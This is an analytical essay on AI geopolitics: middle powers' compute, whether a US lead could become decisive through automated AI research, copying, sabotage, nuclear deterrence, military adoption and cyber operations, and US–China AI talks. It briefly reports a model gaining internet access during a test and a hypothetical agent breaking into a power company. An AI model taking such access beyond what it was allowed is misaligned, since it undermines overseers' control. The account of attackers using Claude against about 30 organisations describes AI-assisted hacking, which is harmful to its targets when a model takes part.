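Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues that middle powers can avoid joining either camp and make AI more multipolar. Many are trying to build "sovereign AI", which usually means having enough computing power and expertise of their own that a foreign supplier cannot easily coerce them. The table shows their starting positions. Most of the data-centre figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. These figures include announced projects as well as completed ones.

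| | AI data centres | What others need from them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Britain and Norway | about 2 GW by the end of 2026 | ASML's chipmaking machines |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 8.5 GW announced | money, energy and sites |
| India | 5 GW announced | software engineers and a huge market |
| South Korea | 4 GW announced | most of the world's high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | sites of several hundred megawatts planned | chipmaking tools and materials |

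The announced projects are large, given that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026. But some may never be built, and the one-gigawatt project in Kenya has stalled. American companies will also own or run many of the data centres that are built, as in Qatar.

Models are the weakest point for countries other than the United States and China. The French company Mistral is the best-known developer outside those two. Among the articles Dunivin studied that compared several families of models, the share that included Mistral's fell from 20.6% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2026. The Decoder's list of the ten leading sources of model downloads in 2025 does not include the Gulf states, India, Japan or South Korea.

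Lack of compute cannot fully explain this. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and China has about 10% even when smuggled chips are included. Yet Chinese developers trail the American frontier by months, and no European developer is close. Europe also lacks companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba that concentrate their chips and engineers on competitive general-purpose models. Bruegel adds that Europe has no AI chip designer of global importance and no equivalent of Nvidia's software.

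Some middle powers have a different kind of strength because they control parts of the supply chain. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, or SK Hynix stopped shipping memory, most of the world's AI chip production would suffer, so it is risky for Washington to put too much pressure on the Netherlands or South Korea. So far, though, the United States has used this control more than the countries that hold it. It persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Using this control against the United States would badly hurt the countries that did so, because their own companies depend on American customers and on the same chips.

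### Pooling, building or taking sides

Middle powers could pool their resources, and French and German leaders want European countries to do so. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have slightly more than 5% of world computing capacity in 2031 under current plans. It suggests that Europe could aim for 15% with a much more ambitious policy, the same share it projects for China, with most of the gain coming from the American share. But it measures capacity by electricity use, which overstates China's capacity because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. With 15%, a pooled European effort could therefore have more usable compute than China, if governments could agree on where to build, whom to fund and who gets to use the chips.

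A country could also build its own model, which is far cheaper if it starts from a published one. Graylin thinks Chinese open-weight models are becoming the usual basis for such projects in developing countries. A government that runs a modified Qwen on chips it owns is well protected against a sudden cut-off. It still depends on Alibaba or another developer for improvements and on Nvidia for hardware, so its dependence is split between two countries. A model a year old may be good enough for translation or processing tax returns, but probably not for defending networks against the newest hacking models.

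Countries that align with a great power get the best technology soonest. Qatar has chosen to do this, and most American allies have in practice done the same. It works well as long as their interests coincide with Washington's. These countries can protect themselves by hosting data centres at home and keeping an open-weight model in reserve, which costs much less than trying to match OpenAI.

### Whether AI is bipolar

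AI is bipolar in terms of who builds frontier models, but closer to unipolar in computing power. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70% of world capacity in 2031, more than four times China's share. Chip production, however, depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan that neither the United States nor China could quickly replace.

Al Majalla describes a world dividing into an American and a Chinese camp as both governments make it harder to mix their technology. That may still happen, but open-weight models have so far worked against it. A company in São Paulo can run Qwen, a Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in an American cloud company's data centre without belonging to either camp.

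The weaker part of the claim that AI is "bipolar in a multipolar world" is that the world is multipolar. The world has two great powers by Lind's historical test and only one by Brooks and Wohlforth's. Sovereign AI will not make India or Saudi Arabia another. The middle powers can bargain over access and prices, and some can threaten serious damage to the chip supply. That leverage does not make them great powers, but it does make them harder to coerce, as nuclear weapons did for Britain and France in the Cold War.

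## Whether a lead in AI changes the balance of power

The critics' fifth premise is that a lead in AI matters for national power. Some mean that a country only a few months ahead could end up dominating everyone else. For that to happen, AI would have to greatly speed up its own development, and the leader would have to turn better software into military power before its rivals copied it or interfered. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the claim about AI research and much less to the claim about military power. The clearest effect so far is in hacking, where a lead gives an advantage that lasts for months.

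### How a few months could become decisive

Suppose an American company builds a model that can do the work of its best researchers. It runs thousands of copies, which find better training methods and build a model that is even better at research. By the time a Chinese company reaches the same point eight months later, the American company has made far more progress than eight months of ordinary work would have produced. The US government uses the newest models to break into Chinese networks, protect its own and design weapons, until it has what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that China can no longer resist it.

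Anthropic's *2028* makes a milder version of the argument, describing a compute lead that compounds. Many leaders of AI companies expect larger models to keep improving predictably. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics.

### An eight-month gap at two speeds

The future of the American lead depends heavily on the pace of research. Suppose American developers are ahead of Chinese developers by the amount of progress made in eight months at today's pace. If both sides keep that pace, the gap stays the same.

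Now suppose that models above a certain level make research three times as fast. American developers reach that level today and Chinese developers reach it in eight months. In the meantime the Americans gain 24 units and the Chinese gain eight, so

gap = 8 + 24 − 8 = 24 units.

After that, both sides work at triple speed, and the Chinese developers stay eight calendar months behind, which equals 24 months of progress at the original speed.

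A shortage of chips in China could widen the gap further, because automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If China could only double its speed as a result, the gap would grow by one unit a month. But if Chinese developers could copy whatever American companies had three months earlier, the gap would be only nine units.

| Gap in units | Now | After 8 months | After 20 months |
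|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's pace | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Both triple their speed, China eight months later | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| The United States triples its speed, China only doubles | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| The United States triples its speed, China copies after three months | 8 | 9 | 9 |

A gap of 36 units equals three years of progress at today's pace, or roughly the difference between the best models of late 2023 and those of today. Although a country with that gap would still have its army, it would be in serious trouble defending its networks with 2023 models against today's.

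### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Faster coding can leave research almost as slow as before. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as ever, then

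overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of the time between an idea and a tested result, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research as a whole would then go only 1.22 times as fast. To triple the pace, AI would have to make about three-quarters of the process ten times as fast. It would therefore have to shorten much of the time that researchers now spend choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

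AI is improving at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent then ran them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the efficiency carries over to larger projects, developers will get more out of each chip, which would ease the bottleneck that faster coding doesn't remove. But choosing what to work on for a year is harder than any of the eight tasks.

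The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

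DeepMind's index is better evidence than an interview, but it covers only one company and ends in October. Scores on Epoch AI's index jumped in the autumn, which suggests the opposite, but the jump could also be due to more compute or to companies releasing models they had held back over the summer. Some speed-up at the leading companies is likely, but nobody has shown one close to threefold.

### Copying and sabotage

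In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the contest is too close for either country to break away, because Chinese developers follow within months at a fraction of the cost. Drexel also wrote in June that even many optimistic researchers had become more sceptical of a runaway take-off. At least some forecasters have since become less sceptical, as the AI Futures Project's forecast shows.

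The better objection is that rivals can copy AI advances quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build attacks on software about four months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, considers software and know-how almost impossible to secure, and cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. He goes too far in saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking, since it was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks in CAISI's tests.

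Copying would be harder in the scenario that worries people most, in which AI automates AI research. Developers can distil a model only if they can send it questions, and a company could keep its best research model to itself and use it only to build the next one. Rivals would then have to steal the model's parameters or discover the methods themselves. They would also need chips to run a stolen model, and a country with a fifth of the compute could run only about a fifth as many copies.

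A rival that could not copy the leader's AI might turn to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that saw another nearing dominance would hack the other's AI projects or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. They think this threat would deter any state from trying to dominate, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

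Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know how advanced the other's AI is. Satellite images can show the cooling units on a data centre's roof, but not the capabilities of the AI systems trained inside. Gradual progress also gives a rival no obvious moment to act. The threat of attack may still make a close race more dangerous, because China might attack when the US lead looked decisive but was not yet.

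### Bombs, factories and slow paperwork

Better software would not remove China's nuclear weapons. China had at least 600 warheads in 2025, by the estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Suppose AI helped the United States plan a surprise attack that had a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, the probability that none survived would be

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024,

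or about one in 400, and on average six would survive. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the chance that at least one survived would be 45%. In reality the chances are linked, since sinking one submarine destroys all its missiles and a cyberattack on China's command system might disable many weapons at once. An attack of that kind is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. But the attacker could not test it in advance, and if it failed, American cities would pay for the mistake.

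The United States once had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but Graylin and Drexel both point out that it lasted only four years, from 1945 to 1949. That is still much longer than any recent lead in AI, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Graylin argues that an AI lead would also fade within weeks or months unless the leading country was willing to use it for an all-out first strike. That country might coerce others without striking, but its threats would have to be believable, and American threats against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union often were not.

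Manufacturing also takes time. A model might design a better drone in an afternoon, but a manufacturer still has to get the motors and batteries, test the drone and build 100,000 of them. China is better placed than the United States to do most of that. AI-controlled factories could eventually shorten the process, but the country with the most factories might gain the most from that change.

Armed forces also take a long time to approve new software. According to Graylin, a model can take more than 12 months to clear for classified American military work. He cites reports that American forces used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan this year's operations against Iran. If those reports are right, they were using a weaker model than ones anyone in China could download. A capability lead of four to nine months gives little advantage to armed forces that are 20 months behind their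 own country's companies.

This delay is a choice, so Washington can shorten it. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies face fewer delays, partly because the government reviews models before companies release them. But Drexel notes that China's rules require those models to uphold "core socialist values". A model can pass a political review and still be too unreliable to guide a missile.

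### What the armed forces have bought

Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow the current kind, which relies on networks and sensors. They expect AI to help commanders decide faster than the enemy and to coordinate large numbers of unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as on the horizon.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys commercial AI models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Open-weight models suit an army because the developer cannot see how the army uses them.

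Private companies hold the American lead in AI capability, and the armed forces have to negotiate for access to it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $800 million would be about a thousandth of the annual defence budget. The companies also control what they sell. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

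A procurement notice shows what an army wants, and a vehicle at an exhibition shows at most that a prototype works, so neither is evidence that AI would help to win a battle. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so evidence about its forces comes from exercises and purchases. American forces have used AI in a war against Iran, but they were far stronger than Iran's forces anyway, so it is hard to tell what the AI contributed.

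### Hacking

The evidence from cyber operations is much better, because investigators have studied real attacks that used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude is an American model, so the American lead had not kept this ability from the Chinese group.

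Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. They used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Most of the present harm therefore comes from widely available AI, and a frontier lead does little to prevent it.

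A lead matters more for finding flaws that nobody knew about. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to stay ahead. The makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to repair flaws in their browser before Chinese models could exploit them. A hospital that has not updated its software for three years does not benefit from such repairs. A lead could also help American spies, or let the United States disable Chinese networks at the start of a war. These are real advantages in a conflict between the United States and China, but both countries remain great powers.

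### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

People who disagree about chip sales or safety rules often disagree about what AI will become. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, try to make assumptions about AI's future explicit. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit long-lasting limits, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to develop the most advanced AI. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the right American policy differs among them.

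| Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls as far as possible, talk to China about loss of control |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, pace development for safety, share selectively with allies |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and strengthen cyber and biological defences |
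| Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences, invest in robotics, spread American systems |
| No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily, keep chip controls, adopt AI quickly |
| No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, expect less from chip controls |
| No | Easy | No | Make American systems the default abroad, as in the contest over 5G |

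Mowshowitz's case against chip sales belongs in the top half of the table, and Krishnan's view that winning means market share belongs near the bottom. Each could be right under the conditions he assumes.

The evidence from 2026 fits the "easy" rows better than the "hard" ones, because Chinese developers catch up within four to nine months. China also does not seem to be racing in Sullivan and Feldman's sense, and most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, according to The Wire China. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

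Sullivan and Feldman think that if catching up in AI is easy, the value of chip controls depends on why it is easy. Controls would be nearly useless if China had enough good chips of its own, but could still delay China if it were catching up through distillation, theft or shared know-how. China is far from having enough chips, so the controls have some value even if catching up is easy.

The framework gives no probabilities, so a government told to hedge against eight futures can justify almost any policy. It is more useful for identifying measures that help in most of those futures. Sullivan and Feldman list compute, energy, basic research, domestic and foreign talent, manufacturing and allies. Frey's complaints about research cuts and visas therefore don't depend on whether superintelligence is near, though the dispute over the H200 partly does.

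Graylin argues that no country can win the AI race for good, because AI improves continuously and rivals can reproduce each advance. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or each can hunt hares alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In Graylin's view, the United States is chasing superintelligence (the stag) alone, while China pursues practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and schools (the hares). He proposes that both countries focus on such uses first and pursue superintelligence together later.

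In a stag hunt, nobody can catch the stag alone, so Graylin's comparison assumes that no country could build superintelligence alone, which those who fear a decisive lead dispute. The comparison works better if the stag is safe superintelligence, which may well require both countries to hold back.

He also argues that countries that deal with each other repeatedly do best by cooperating first and then copying the other side's moves. This works only while each side expects further rounds. If one government believes that superintelligence will end the rounds, it has a reason to cheat just before then, and the other has a reason to expect cheating. Belief in a decisive lead can therefore make cooperation harder even if the belief is false.

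### The lead as bargaining power

In May 2026, when Trump met Xi in Beijing, Bessent gave another reason to value the lead. He said the two governments could discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead", and he doubted the talks would go the same way if China were as far ahead. On this view, even people who care more about safety than about beating China should want a larger lead.

In each side's account, the other entered AI talks out of weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

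China has never led in frontier models, so nobody has seen how it would negotiate while ahead. The Cold War gives mixed evidence on how a lead affects arms control. In 1946, while the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1963 the two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests, although the United States had several times as many warheads. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were much closer to parity. A country that is behind may want limits because they hold back the leader, or refuse them because they would keep it behind.

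A country that leads in AI may also have less interest in limits. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Drexel thinks Washington is missing an opportunity. He argues that American diplomacy on nuclear weapons did more to defeat the Soviet Union than nuclear superiority did, partly because limits on the number of weapons let the United States compete on quality at lower cost.

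The agreements so far are modest. On September 20, days before Xi came to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The United States kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The summit that followed produced a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

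The White House said the United States and China would both use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is also unclear when either side would use the channel. A model gaining internet access during a test, as one of OpenAI's did that same month, may or may not count as an incident. By mid-November neither government had said who would answer a warning or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A channel could help even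 without detailed rules. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, by his account, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This commitment is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because Bessent did not define a "major" operation or describe any way to check compliance, and human involvement could mean only that an officer spends ten seconds approving an AI system's target list.

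None of this required the United States to give up any of its lead, or China to accept limits on its models. The US rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Modest safety talks have therefore continued despite tighter controls, at least for now. A treaty limiting how powerful a model either country could train would be much harder to reach, because China would probably ask for chips in return.
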